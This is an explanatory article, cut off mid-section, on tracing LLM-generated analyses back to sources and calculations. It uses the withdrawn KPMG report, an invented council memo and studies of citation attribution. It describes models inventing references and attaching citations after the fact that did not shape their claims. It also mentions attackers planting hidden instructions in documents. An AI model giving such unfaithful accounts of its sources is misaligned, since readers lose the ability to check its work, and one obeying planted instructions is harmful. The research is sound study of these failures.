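# Transparency and traceability of LLM-generated analyses: effects on trust and error detection

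## What there is to trace in an LLM's analysis

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text, and people now use LLMs to write analyses such as market reports, literature reviews, policy memos and critiques of other people's arguments. The text often comes with material meant to show its origins, such as citations, a log of searches, the code behind a figure or an account of the model's reasoning. *Output transparency* is how far a reader can see what a particular text is based on, how the system made it and where it is uncertain. This is distinct from a developer's disclosures about the model itself, such as its training data or test results. *Traceability* is the part of output transparency that lets a reader follow a given claim back to the source, calculation or reasoning behind it. A *trace* is any record a system shows or stores of where an output came from.

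### The KPMG report

In October 2025 KPMG International, the coordinating body of one of the "big four" accounting and consulting firms, published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*. Its case studies described companies and public bodies that KPMG said were already using AI agents, systems that carry out a task over several steps and choose their actions as they go. KPMG withdrew the report in June 2026. GPTZero, which sells the citation checker it used, gives the fullest account of the errors in *Chasing the Hallucinations*. The Financial Times then verified the findings with organisations in the case studies. According to Business Today's (2026) summary of their replies, UBS called the statement that it used AI agents across investment advice and risk management "factually incorrect". Swiss Federal Railways said an account of its journey-planning agents was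 "not accurate", Transport for London called a passage about agents that predict congestion "misleading", and NHS Greater Manchester disputed a description of agents that organised patient records and predicted hospital readmissions.

*KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPTZero attributed the errors to AI hallucinations. A *hallucination* is plausible generated content that is false or has no basis in the source or data it should rest on. GPTZero inferred this mainly from the pattern of mistakes, arguing that a human author would not keep paraphrasing titles or enter a topic where the author's name belongs. It also ran its AI-text detector on some of the case studies, but this is weaker evidence because critics have often faulted such detectors for false positives (Fortune, 2026). The AI system and the extent of its involvement remain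 unconfirmed in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026), and KPMG has said that employees may have breached its internal rules on AI use. Anyone with a search engine can, however, repeat the check of whether a cited work exists.

The report had 45 endnotes, each attached to a case study. The endnotes generally gave a title, a publisher or website and a year, but no web address. GPTZero judged that five pointed accurately to a real source, 28 loosely matched a real source but had a paraphrased title or other wrong details, and 12 were too vague to match to any source. For the 33 matched endnotes, it also judged whether the source supported the case study. Cross-tabulating the two sets of verdicts gives the following counts.

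| GPTZero's verdict on the citation | Source supports the case study | Supports it in part | Does not support it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Unsure | 5 | 1 | 6 | 12 |
| Hallucinated | 6 | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| Impossible to match | – | – | – | 12 |

These labels are rough. GPTZero did not check every claim, and it gave one citation only "partial support" because the source was of poor quality. Even so, only one of the five accurate citations had a source that fully supported the text, while 11 of the 12 supporting sources were cited with a doubtful or garbled reference. A checker that tests only whether references are well formed would have passed the endnote on UBS.

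That endnote had the correct title of a real article in FinTech Magazine, so a reader could have searched for it and found that the article described no agentic behaviour. A reader could have doubted the case study on the Japanese railway company JR East without searching, because its endnote for AI agents gave the year 2019, about five years before such products reached the market. In the customer story cited for the Dutch telecoms company KPN, the "agents" were human staff.

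Other statements could not be traced to a specific source. One endnote consisted of a retailer's web domain, the phrase "AI-enhanced Retail Logistics" and a year, which did not identify a document a reader could open. KPMG credited "KPMG research" for the statement that 55% of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority, yet its own *CEO Outlook*, published the same month, reported that 71% called AI "a top investment priority". Both figures might be right, since the wordings differ, but a reader had no way to check. Only records of the production process, not an endnote, could show how the sentence about UBS came about. A model may have misread the article, or generated the sentence first and attached the article afterwards, or a person may have added the agents while editing.

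### How a model produces an analysis

An LLM generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given all the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text of *T* tokens is therefore a product:

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

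The probability an LLM assigns to a text is a product of token probabilities, none of which measures whether the text is true. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) treat hallucinations as inherent in systems that optimise the probability of token sequences. After the words "Forbes, July", the token "2025" can be highly probable whether or not Forbes ran the article. A reference that the model generated from its training alone looks the same as one it copied from a document.

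Developers reduce this problem by connecting the model to tools. OpenAI's guide to o3-deep-research, an older model built to write long reports with sources, describes the sequence. In ChatGPT, an intermediate model first asks the user clarifying questions, and an intermediate model then rewrites the request as a longer prompt. The research model works from this rewritten prompt rather than from what the user typed. It searches the web, opens pages, looks for passages in them, queries private files if it has access to any, and can write and run code. The results of each call are added to the text the model continues from. It then generates the report with inline citations. The report's sentences are still predictions, but the model conditions them on retrieved pages as well as the prompt, which makes a correct statement more likely but does not guarantee one.

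Before it answers, the model also generates a *reasoning trace*, intermediate text that researchers also call a chain of thought. Users of the large commercial models do not see it. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, the developer's interface never returns the raw text. It can return a *reasoning summary*, a shortened version written by a different model, but on newer models it does so only if the developer asks. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, which covers GPT-5.5, describes a similar arrangement, with an optional summary and a count of the hidden tokens. In its sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens (about 86%) were hidden reasoning. Google's *Gemini thinking* likewise describes summaries of "raw thoughts" for the Gemini 3 series. Developers can see the full trace in models that anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *How to handle the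 raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains where to find it in the output of the company's open model, and adds that the company's hosted models do not offer this feature.

A user can also ask the model why it answered as it did. The reply is a *post-hoc explanation*, a justification generated after the answer. The model writes it token by token, as it wrote the answer, and does not look it up in a stored record.

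| Step | What it can leave behind | What it does not leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the request | The rewritten prompt, if the developer's own software does the rewriting and keeps it | The user's unstated intentions |
| Generating tokens | The probability of each token, on request | Any link from a phrase to the training texts that shaped it |
| Searching and opening pages | A list of searches and opened pages; the sources found, on request | Which passage influenced which sentence |
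| Running code | The code call; its outputs, on request | The reason for choosing that calculation |
| Reasoning | A token count, an encrypted copy and sometimes a summary | The readable raw text, on most commercial models |
| Writing the final text | The text and its inline citations | The origin of any sentence without a citation |

Much of the middle column depends on what a developer chooses to request and display. In OpenAI's interface, search sources, code outputs, file-search results and token probabilities are optional. According to OpenAI's *Introduction to the Deep Research API*, a single response can include the final answer, inline citations, summaries of the reasoning steps and source metadata. But a person who later receives the analysis as a finished document may have only what is in the bottom row of the table, as KPMG's readers did.

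Even a complete log would not establish where each sentence in the report came from. An entry for an opened page shows only that the page's text was available to the model. A given sentence may have come from training, from another page, or from a blend of several sources.

### True, supported and faithful

A sentence in an analysis usually contains several assertions, and evaluators often split it into *atomic claims* that can each be checked separately. KPMG's sentence about UBS contained at least three: that the bank used AI agents for investment advice, that it used them for risk management, and that they ran on a custom platform built by Microsoft. A source can support one of these claims without supporting the others.

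An atomic claim is *true* if it matches the facts. It is *supported* if a reader who opens the cited source and reads the passage in context finds the claim there. A trace is *faithful* if it accurately records what produced the output. Each of these properties can hold without the others, though people often conflate them under a word like "grounded" or "explainable".

A claim can be supported by its source and still be false. GPTZero shows ChatGPT and Gemini citing KPMG's report in conversations held after its publication. If a model cited the report for the statement that UBS uses AI agents to give investment advice, the claim would be supported, because the statement appears in the report, but UBS denies it. A claim can also be true but unsupported, as when a model correctly writes that Swiss Federal Railways runs trains to Geneva but cites a page about ticket refunds that does not mention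 Geneva.

Faithfulness is harder to see from the outside. Anthropic's documentation includes a sample in which a model finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The reasoning summary has three divisions:

1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
462 = 3 × 147 + 21
147 = 7 × 21 + 0

A reader can check each line by hand and confirm that the answer, 21, is right. This doesn't show how the model reached 21, because the lines would be just as correct if it had reached the answer another way and the steps had come afterwards. Besides, a second model wrote the summary. To test how the first model reached the answer, researchers have to experiment on it.

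A trace can also be faithful when the claim it leads to is false. If a model averages the wrong column of a spreadsheet, an exact log of the code records that mistake, and a reader could use the log to find it.

### Trust, reliance and verification

*Trust* is a user's belief that a system or its output is reliable. *Reliance* is accepting the output or acting on it. *Verification* is checking a claim against something other than the output itself. A person may try to verify a claim and fail, as with KPMG's 12 unmatchable endnotes.

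Writers on the subject often confuse trust, which is an attitude, with reliance, which is a behaviour. Ryser and colleagues cite a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne twice, once as finding that 66% of employees "rely on" LLM outputs without verifying their accuracy, and once as finding that 66% "trust" them without checking. An analyst with a deadline may use a figure she doubts, while another may trust a system and still open every link. The relevant measure for errors is *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. *Overreliance* means accepting incorrect ones. A citation or a reasoning summary can raise trust without prompting anybody to verify anything, so a rise in trust is not in itself evidence that users catch more mistakes.

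Readers can find some mistakes without an outside source. Ghani, an accounting manager who wrote about the KPMG case and similar ones at other firms, describes a report that EY Canada recalled in May 2026. According to its executive summary, the global market in loyalty points was worth more than $200 billion, and customers had left 30% to 50% of that unused, or $60 billion to $100 billion. In later pages, the unused points alone were worth more than $200 billion. A reader who compared the two passages would have known that at least one was wrong, but would have needed an outside source to find the right figure.

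### An invented memo

The following example is invented, including its towns, documents and figures. The council of Tarnbrook has run a trial of night buses and asks an LLM for a one-page memo on whether to keep them. The model can search the web and has a spreadsheet of bus trips. The memo has five statements, with links to the documents named in (a) and (b).

> (a) According to the council's public notice, the trial covered four routes and ran from March to August 2026.
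>
> (b) Night buses reduce drink-driving crashes, according to an evaluation by the city of Eastmere.
>
> (c) During the trial, 80% of night buses ran on time.
>
> (d) Most night-shift workers at Tarnbrook hospital do not own a car.
>
> (e) The council should make the night buses permanent.

Statement (a) is supported because the notice gives the same routes and months. The link in (b) also works and leads to a real evaluation on the right subject, but the memo makes a stronger claim than the evaluation supports. Eastmere recorded fewer crashes after its night buses started, but its evaluators did not credit the buses with the fall because the police had stepped up roadside checks in the same months. A reader who checks only that the page exists will miss this difference.

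The figure in (c) comes from a spreadsheet of 1,000 trips, in which 540 of the 600 daytime trips and 260 of the 400 night trips were on time. The model's code left out the filter for night trips, so it divided all 800 on-time trips by all 1,000 trips and got 80%. With the filter, the answer is 260 ÷ 400, or 65%. The memo shows neither the code nor the spreadsheet, and 80% is a plausible figure for a bus service.

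Statement (d) has no citation. It may be true, and the model may have read it on a page it opened, but a reader who wants to check it has to search for a source themselves.

The recommendation in (e) is a judgement, so no page could support it the way the notice supports (a). It depends on the other four statements and on how much weight the council gives to safety, punctuality and cost, although the memo doesn't mention cost. A councillor who learned that only 65% of the night buses ran on time, and that the crash evidence was weaker than it appeared in the memo, would have good reason to reopen the question but might still vote to keep the buses.

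## Tracing a claim to its source

Two statements in the Tarnbrook memo have links, one to the council's notice and the other to Eastmere's evaluation. A system can attach links like these while it writes or after it has finished, and the timing affects what a reader can conclude from them.

### How systems attach citations

A system that cites while writing first searches a collection of documents and puts the best-matching passages, each with a number, into the model's *context*, the text the model works from. This is called *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. The prompt includes an instruction to end each sentence with the number of a passage. The model predicts a marker such as "[2]" the same way it predicts any other token, and nothing forces the number to match the passage that shaped the sentence. Some systems split the job into stages. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG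 Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes the stages in Command R+, which Cohere trained for this kind of work. The model predicts which documents are relevant and which it should cite, writes an answer without citations, and then writes one with them.

Alternatively, a system can look for sources after the text is written. RARR does this, and is one of the systems surveyed in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023). A model answers a question, Google Search returns five pages, and the software selects four-sentence snippets relevant to the question. A model then judges whether a snippet gives the same answer as the text.

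*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing sources during writing with adding citations in a second pass, using four datasets and mostly the same small model. The second pass usually found more of the sources it should have found, but citing during writing was more accurate on a set of factual claims. Elaborate methods of citing during writing took longer than the second pass. Giving the model good passages to work from improved the citations more than choosing one approach over the other did.

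Links also differ in how precisely they point.

| The link leads to | What a reader can check | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A whole page or document | That the source exists and is on the right subject; the claim itself only by reading through | Cheap for the system, slow for the reader |
| A passage | Whether that passage supports the claim | The system has to split documents and keep track of positions; the reader still has to look around the passage for conditions |
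| An exact quotation | Whether the words appear in the source, which software can check by searching for them | The system has to copy exactly; a short quotation can leave out a condition |

Even a direct quotation needs checking, because models sometimes invent the quoted words. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) lists invented quotations among the ways citations go wrong. A genuine quotation can also mislead if it omits context. For example, the memo could have quoted Eastmere's evaluators word for word on the fall in crashes but left out the sentence about the police that followed.

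### The attribution test

A reader who has found the right passage still needs a rule for deciding whether it supports the claim. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, supply one that many later evaluators have adopted. They call it *Attributable to Identified Sources*, or AIS. Take a statement *s* and a source *P*. The statement is attributable to the source if an ordinary listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, to this sentence:

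> According to *P*, *s*.

The statement has to make sense on its own once the listener knows the date. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a system that answers a question about the musician George Harrison with "he was 25 years old". To test that against a source, a reader must first restate it in full as "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out". The source gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. It does not give his age at the release, but the statement passes because a listener can work it out from the two dates.

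In their study, raters first saw the statement without the source and decided whether they could understand it. The order matters because a source can make a vague sentence seem clear. The raters then saw the source and judged whether it supported all of the information in the statement. They were told to fail a statement that was misleadingly worded, left out important context or changed even a small detail.

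Raters can still disagree. One of their harder examples gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and the statement to be checked is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the rater has to know that those three films make up the trilogy.

Statement (a) in the memo passes. If the memo had given September instead of August as the end of the trial, the whole statement would have failed, even though the number of routes was right. Evaluators who split the statement into atomic claims would still have passed the number of routes.

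Statement (b) fails because nobody who had read Eastmere's evaluation would agree that, according to the evaluation, night buses reduce drink-driving crashes. A weaker claim, that crashes fell after the night buses started, appears in the evaluation but leaves out important context. To pass under the raters' instructions, the memo would have to add that the police had stepped up roadside checks in the same months.

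The test measures only whether a source supports a statement. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the quality of the source to other measures, so a statement can pass even when its source is wrong. Software often replaces the human listener. This is usually a *natural language inference* classifier, a model that estimates whether one text follows from another.

### How citations fail

The crudest failure is an invented reference. Rao and colleagues recall *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which a New York attorney was sanctioned for submitting a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. The problem has spread to research papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that they contained almost 147,000 non-existent references in 2025 alone. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes invented references from those that cite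 a real paper but get the authors, year or other details wrong. Many of KPMG's endnotes resemble the second kind. A reference that a search fails to find may still be real. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the references in a set of survey papers could not be traced, but a later version corrected this. The software had read the references from PDF files, where a lost space can make a genuine identifier look invented.

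Rao and colleagues draw a similar distinction among dead links by looking up each one in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They call a link *stale* if the archive has a copy, which shows that the page once existed, and *hallucinated* if it doesn't. The archive never saved some real pages, so a link labelled hallucinated may once have worked. Readers can often open the archived copy of a stale link. A stale link is also weak evidence that the system searched the web, if only through an out-of-date index. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking their own links, fewer than 1% of the links in the final answers were confirmed dead.

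Newer systems may have fewer dead links. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), GPT-5.4 produced one broken link in 2,159. But a working link may lead to a page that does not contain the claim. Wallat and colleagues imagine a model that correctly answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany but cites a document about Berlin's nightlife. A reader who skims for the word "Berlin" could easily accept the citation, even though the document contains no statement that Berlin is the capital.

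A lost qualifier, as in statement (b), is harder to spot because the source contains nearly the same claim and the reader has to notice what the memo left out.

A citation can pass the attribution test and still be poor evidence if its source is unsuitable. Suppose the memo had cited a bus manufacturer's brochure stating that night buses reduce crashes. The brochure would support the claim exactly, but a council should not rely on it. Worledge and colleagues address this by adding a second score, *relevance*, which ranks the sources that support a claim. A fact-checker might rank them by trustworthiness, while a report writer might put original studies above summaries of them. Somebody has to choose the ranking, since it depends on the use.

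The last failure is omitting contrary evidence. If a third city, Norwick, had tried night buses and found no change in crashes, a memo could describe a favourable study perfectly and still leave Norwick's out. Worledge and colleagues propose a related measure, the share of all supporting sources that a system cites. Their example is a claim about a drug, which ought to rest on every relevant study. But the measure counts only sources that support the claim, so it would not include Norwick's study. A reader would have to search beyond the memo's own links to find it.

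Some citations are also attached to the wrong words. Wallat and colleagues quote an answer to a question about how long Gabby, a character in the novel *The Choice*, was in a coma. The answer has five citations on the words "novel" and "the choice", which only repeat the question, and none on "three months".

### Whether the cited source produced the claim

A source can support a claim that the model did not take from it. Worledge and colleagues call a source *corroborative* if it supports the output and *contributive* if it helped produce the output. Corroboration depends only on the two texts, so the council's notice would still corroborate statement (a) if a different model had written it. Contribution depends on which model wrote the statement and what that model would have written without the source.

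Wallat and colleagues return to the question about Germany, this time with a document in the context that states that Berlin is the capital. The model may take the answer from the document, or it may generate "Berlin" from what it learned in training (its *parametric memory*) and then attach a document that agrees. The reader sees the same sentence and citation either way. Wallat and colleagues call the second process *post-rationalisation*. Adding citations to finished text in a second pass always works like this, so they regard such citations as unfaithful by design.

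They define a citation as faithful if the document was in the context, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. This requires more than an accurate record of where the statement came from. If a model misread a document and cited it, the citation would fail because the document does not support the statement, even though the citation correctly showed where the mistake came from.

To look for post-rationalisation, Wallat and colleagues took a short phrase for which Command R+ had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another document and asked the question again. A model that cites the documents it used should rarely switch to one that merely contains the phrase. When the new answer repeated the phrase, Command R+ cited the altered document in 12% of cases if the document was chosen at random, and in 57% if the model had previously rated it as relevant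 but not cited it.

The model might have cited some of those documents anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, therefore added a control with the same documents but without the planted words. They used a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and planted four words from its own answer. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

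When the planted words were added to relevant passages that the model had not cited before, the citation followed them for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and for 3% on a set drawn from the web. The model almost never cited these passages in the control, which left out the planted words, so the control does not explain why these figures are so far below 57%. The two studies also used different models, prompts and scoring rules. The control made a large difference for passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. These passages kept their citation in 79% to 90% of cases with the planted words, but they were cited in every case without them, so the high rate is not evidence that the planted words attracted the citations.

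Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited sources more faithfully than the original model. The study could have detected a change of about seven percentage points, so it rules out a large improvement from this kind of training.

Planting shows that a few matching words can move a citation, but it doesn't show where the answer came from. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, test this by changing a fact. If the passages and the answer both give a year, the researchers replace it with a false year throughout the passages, including the titles, and ask the question again. They infer that the model followed the passages if it gives the false year, and that it answered from memory if it gives the original one. Across six open models, the largest with about 15 billion parameters,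 between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that the researchers could classify came from memory. The four larger models attached a citation to at least 89% of their claims from memory.

The size of the change affected the result. For one model, the rate was 4.6% when the false year was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was at least 120 years off, presumably because a year that is far off is easier to reject. The method also needs a number to change, and it creates a conflict between the passages and the model's memory. In ordinary use, the passages and the memory mostly agree, and both may lead the model to the same words.

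Abbas and colleagues argue that checking whether a passage supports a claim cannot expose a post-rationalised citation, because a model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. This reasoning is sound for ordinary documents, but their experiment does not test it. The altered passages no longer contained the remembered number, so a competent checker should have rejected those claims. The classifiers in the experiment did no better than chance, which shows that they often missed a changed number.

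van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model instead. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on simple questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, and copied pieces of its internal activity from one run into the other. They then measured whether the model became more likely to open a citation bracket or to end the sentence. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", much depended on whether the word "Uganda" in the question matched the same word in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. They conclude that the decision to cite can run alongside the production of the answer rather than follow from it, though their evidence comes from one small model and mostly from questions about single facts.

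If the council's notice gives the dates in statement (a), it is good evidence for those dates whether or not the model used it. Abbas and colleagues therefore seem to go too far in holding that a passage which did not produce a claim cannot confirm it. Whether the model used the notice matters more when a reader assumes that a different notice would have changed what the model wrote. Suppose the council extended the trial to October and updated the notice. A model that answered from memory could still write "August" and link to the new page.

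### Removing parts of the context

A more general way to find out what a statement depended on is to remove parts of the context and see how likely the model is to write the same statement without them. *Leave-one-out* removes one part at a time. The score for part *i* is:

score(i) = log P(statement | whole context) − log P(statement | context without i)

A large positive score means that the statement becomes much less likely when that part of the context is removed. *Jevidence* (2026) notes that scoring a context with *m* parts takes *m* + 1 runs of the model. The method can miss a source when two sentences give the same information. Removing either one leaves the other in place, so both can score close to zero.

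ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) introduced in *ContextCite*, removes many parts at once, at random:

1. Split the context into parts, usually sentences.
2. Make a random selection in which each sentence has an even chance of staying in.
3. Run the model on that selection and record the probability *p* of the original statement. The model does not write a new answer.
4. Convert *p* to log odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, whereas log odds have no limits, so a straight-line formula fits them better.
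5. Repeat, then fit a linear model to the results:

log odds ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here *v* is 1 if a sentence stayed in the context and 0 if it did not. The weight *w* is the sentence's score, and *b* is the estimate for an empty context.

Statement (b) makes a small example, with invented probabilities. Suppose the context consists of three sentences from Eastmere's evaluation:

- A: Drink-driving crashes fell in the year after the night buses started.
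- B: We do not credit the buses, because police stepped up roadside checks in the same months.
- C: The buses run from midnight to 5 a.m.

The software makes four random selections and measures how likely the model is to write "Night buses reduce drink-driving crashes".

| Sentences left in | Probability of the statement | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50% | 0 |
| A and C | 73% | 1 |
| B and C | 1.8% | −4 |
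| None | 4.7% | −3 |

The last row gives b = −3. Subtracting that from the other rows leaves three equations:

w_A + w_B = 3
w_A + w_C = 4
w_B + w_C = −1

The solution is w_A = 4, w_B = −1 and w_C = 0. Sentence A made the statement much more likely, sentence B made it somewhat less likely, and sentence C had no effect. The method therefore identifies sentence A, which the model overinterpreted, as the source. A search for supporting sentences would return nothing, because none of the three supports the statement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give this kind of misreading as a reason to trace which sentences contributed to a statement as well as which ones support it.

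Random removal also helps with duplicates. Suppose two sentences both report the fall in crashes, and the log odds are 1 if either is present and −3 if both are missing. Leave-one-out gives each a score of 0. Over all four combinations, the average log odds are 1 with a given sentence and −1 without it, so the linear fit gives each sentence a weight of 2. The fit is only approximate. It predicts log odds of 2 when both sentences are present, but the true value is 1.

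A real context has far more sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit the model with LASSO, a form of regression that sets small weights to zero, reasoning that a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one of their examples, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. They tested ContextCite with two small models on question answering and news summaries by removing the highest-scoring sentences and measuring how far the probability of the statement fell. It did as well as or better than leave-one-out and other baselines. It could also flag hidden instructions that an attacker had planted in a document to control the answer, giving the planted text the highest score more than 95% of the time.

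The person reading a finished memo cannot usually do any of this. It takes the original context and access to the model's probabilities. It also takes time, and *Tokengeist* (2026) puts the cost at 64 runs for each statement. Several recent projects try to reduce the cost or extend the method:

- AT2, which *Jevidence* uses as a comparison, estimates the effect of removing text from the model's attention weights, the numbers that control how strongly one token draws on another.
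- *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) works out how many runs are enough to estimate every leave-one-out score at once.
- *TracLLM* (2025) looks for a better method for very long contexts, where it found that ContextCite did less well.
- *Tokengeist* deals with conversations in which an agent's answer draws on an earlier message that itself drew on a source. Following the chain back step by step gave better results than applying ContextCite once to the whole conversation.

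Claims that came from the model's memory are harder to recognise. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected that no part of the context would get a strong score for such a claim. Abbas and colleagues tested this on the claims they had already classified by changing numbers. They scored each method by the chance that it would rank a random claim from memory above a random claim from the passages, where guessing gives 0.5. ContextCite scored 0.507. Their explanation is that removing a passage shows how much it added to a claim's probability, not where the claim came from. If the model can already answer without the passage, removing it may barely lower that probability, even if the model would have followed the passage when it conflicted with memory.

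Rules for turning the scores into a verdict also have problems. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adapts leave-one-out by calculating each part's share of the sum of the positive scores. With *k* parts, any part with a share of at least 1/k counts as a source, and the rest count as covered by the model's memory. But the largest share is always at least 1/k, so the rule credits some part of the context whenever any score is above zero, however slightly.

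The best signal in Abbas and colleagues' comparison was how much the passages changed the model's probabilities for the disputed number, which scored about 0.79 on average. This signal still does not separate what a model could have answered without the passages from what it used. One model could answer 220 of the claims without any passages, yet it followed the altered passages on 191 of them, so a warning label based on this signal would have been wrong more often than right.

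### Matching an answer to training text

If a claim came from a model's memory, one could in principle trace it to a training document by removing the document, retraining the model and comparing the answers. Worledge and colleagues illustrate this with the diameter of the moon, which a model gives as 3,475 kilometres. The removed document would count as a contributor if the retrained model answered "at least 3,000 kilometres", but not if it answered "3,475,000 metres", which has the same content as the original answer. Retraining a large model for every document would take too much computation, and so would mathematical shortcuts for estimating the effect at that scale.

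OLMoTrace makes a simpler comparison. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built it for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. It searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, for stretches of text that also appear in the model's answer:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data. A sorted index of the training text makes this fast.
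2. It keeps the most distinctive ones. The software multiplies together how common each token is, so long stretches with rare words get the lowest results. For an answer of 458 tokens, the average in their test, it keeps 23.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It merges stretches that overlap and snippets from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how many words they share with the question and the answer, and colours them by relevance.

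In one example, an OLMo model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. OLMoTrace highlights the words and shows documents that contain them, often with the address of the original web page, so a reader can judge how reliable the page is. The search took about 4.5 seconds on average.

Liu and colleagues warn that users should not treat matching documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. The model may have learned about the Space Needle from hundreds of pages that word the fact differently, and the page with the exact match may not have affected the answer. The matching page might also quote the sentence to correct it.

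Finding no match is also weak evidence, because a small change of wording breaks the match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with the variables renamed. Each new name split the matching text into shorter pieces that many programs share, and for longer extracts the true source often no longer ranked first.

If an OLMo model had written the Tarnbrook memo, a councillor could run OLMoTrace on statement (d), which has no citation. A match for "do not own a car" might lead to a page about night-shift workers at another hospital, which would give the councillor no reason to believe the claim about Tarnbrook's night-shift workers.

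## Tracing a figure to the calculation behind it

Statement (c) in the Tarnbrook memo, that 80% of night buses ran on time, has no link. A link to the spreadsheet would help only a little, because the model calculated the figure and it isn't in the file. A reader who opened the spreadsheet would see that the data exist, but would have to guess which rows the model counted and which numbers it divided.

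*Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) argues that in scientific papers written with an LLM, a bibliographic citation cannot fully validate a number from an experiment. It calls for linking each such number to records of the run that produced it, including the code version, a fingerprint of the data file, the settings, the logs and the output.

### Code, output and logs

Many chatbots let users open the code behind an answer. The code records the calculation exactly, and anyone with the data can rerun it. But many readers can't follow code, and the steps behind one figure may be spread over several pieces of it. The console output (what the code printed) is easier to match to the text, but readers can't tell from a bare "0.8" what it measures.

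A *run log* records each step an agent took and which step started it. The starting step is the *parent* and the step it started is the *child*. A log for statement (c) might look like this:

- Write the memo
  - Model decides to calculate punctuality
    - Code runs on the spreadsheet: on-time trips ÷ all trips
      - Output: 0.8
  - Model writes statement (c)

The log accurately shows which code ran and what it output, but it does not link the "80%" in the memo to the output "0.8", so a reader has to match the digits. In a long report with thousands of stored results, the same digits can appear in several places.

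*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined papers that AI agents had written for a benchmark that publishes each agent's files along with its paper. Annotators checked 211 reported results and found no proper support for 53. Only six of the 53 were missing from the agent's files. The other 47 were there but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. For example, one agent reported 1.57 as a multiplier for the extra operations in a quantum circuit, but the matching entry in its files was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds. Software that only looked for each value somewhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers.

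Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the same value in the files. It then repeats the comparison with slightly altered numbers to test whether a match that good could be a coincidence. Annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. It certified only about a quarter of all the results, but most of the rest were traceable too, so the lack of a certificate is not evidence of a mistake. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, accepted nearly all the traceable numbers but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones.

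Agents that read company filings make similar mistakes. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-6 Astra how many shares in the games company Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group held at the end of 2022. It answered 256, which was the holding of one firm in the group, while the whole group held 2,854,645. *NumTrace* therefore scores the *value* (whether the digits and arithmetic match the source) separately from the *binding* (whether the number refers to what the sentence describes). Among the claims that failed any check, 68% to 82% had the right value and the wrong binding, depending on the agent. These include correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs, as in statement (c). The range is 54% to 72% without claims whose only binding failure was a calculated result that differed from the reference answer.

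Tagging each number with its source narrows the search but does not remove this problem. In *ScientistOne* (2026), the system that writes the paper attaches a log line to every sentence containing a number. Software then compares the number with that line, and 627 of 639 numbers matched to within 5%. Because the software compares only values, it would also pass a number tagged to a log line from a different run if the values matched.

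### Linking a figure to its steps

In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) attach the whole calculation to the figure. They call the steps and results behind a figure its *analytic provenance*. Their system analyses records of website visits, known as sessions.

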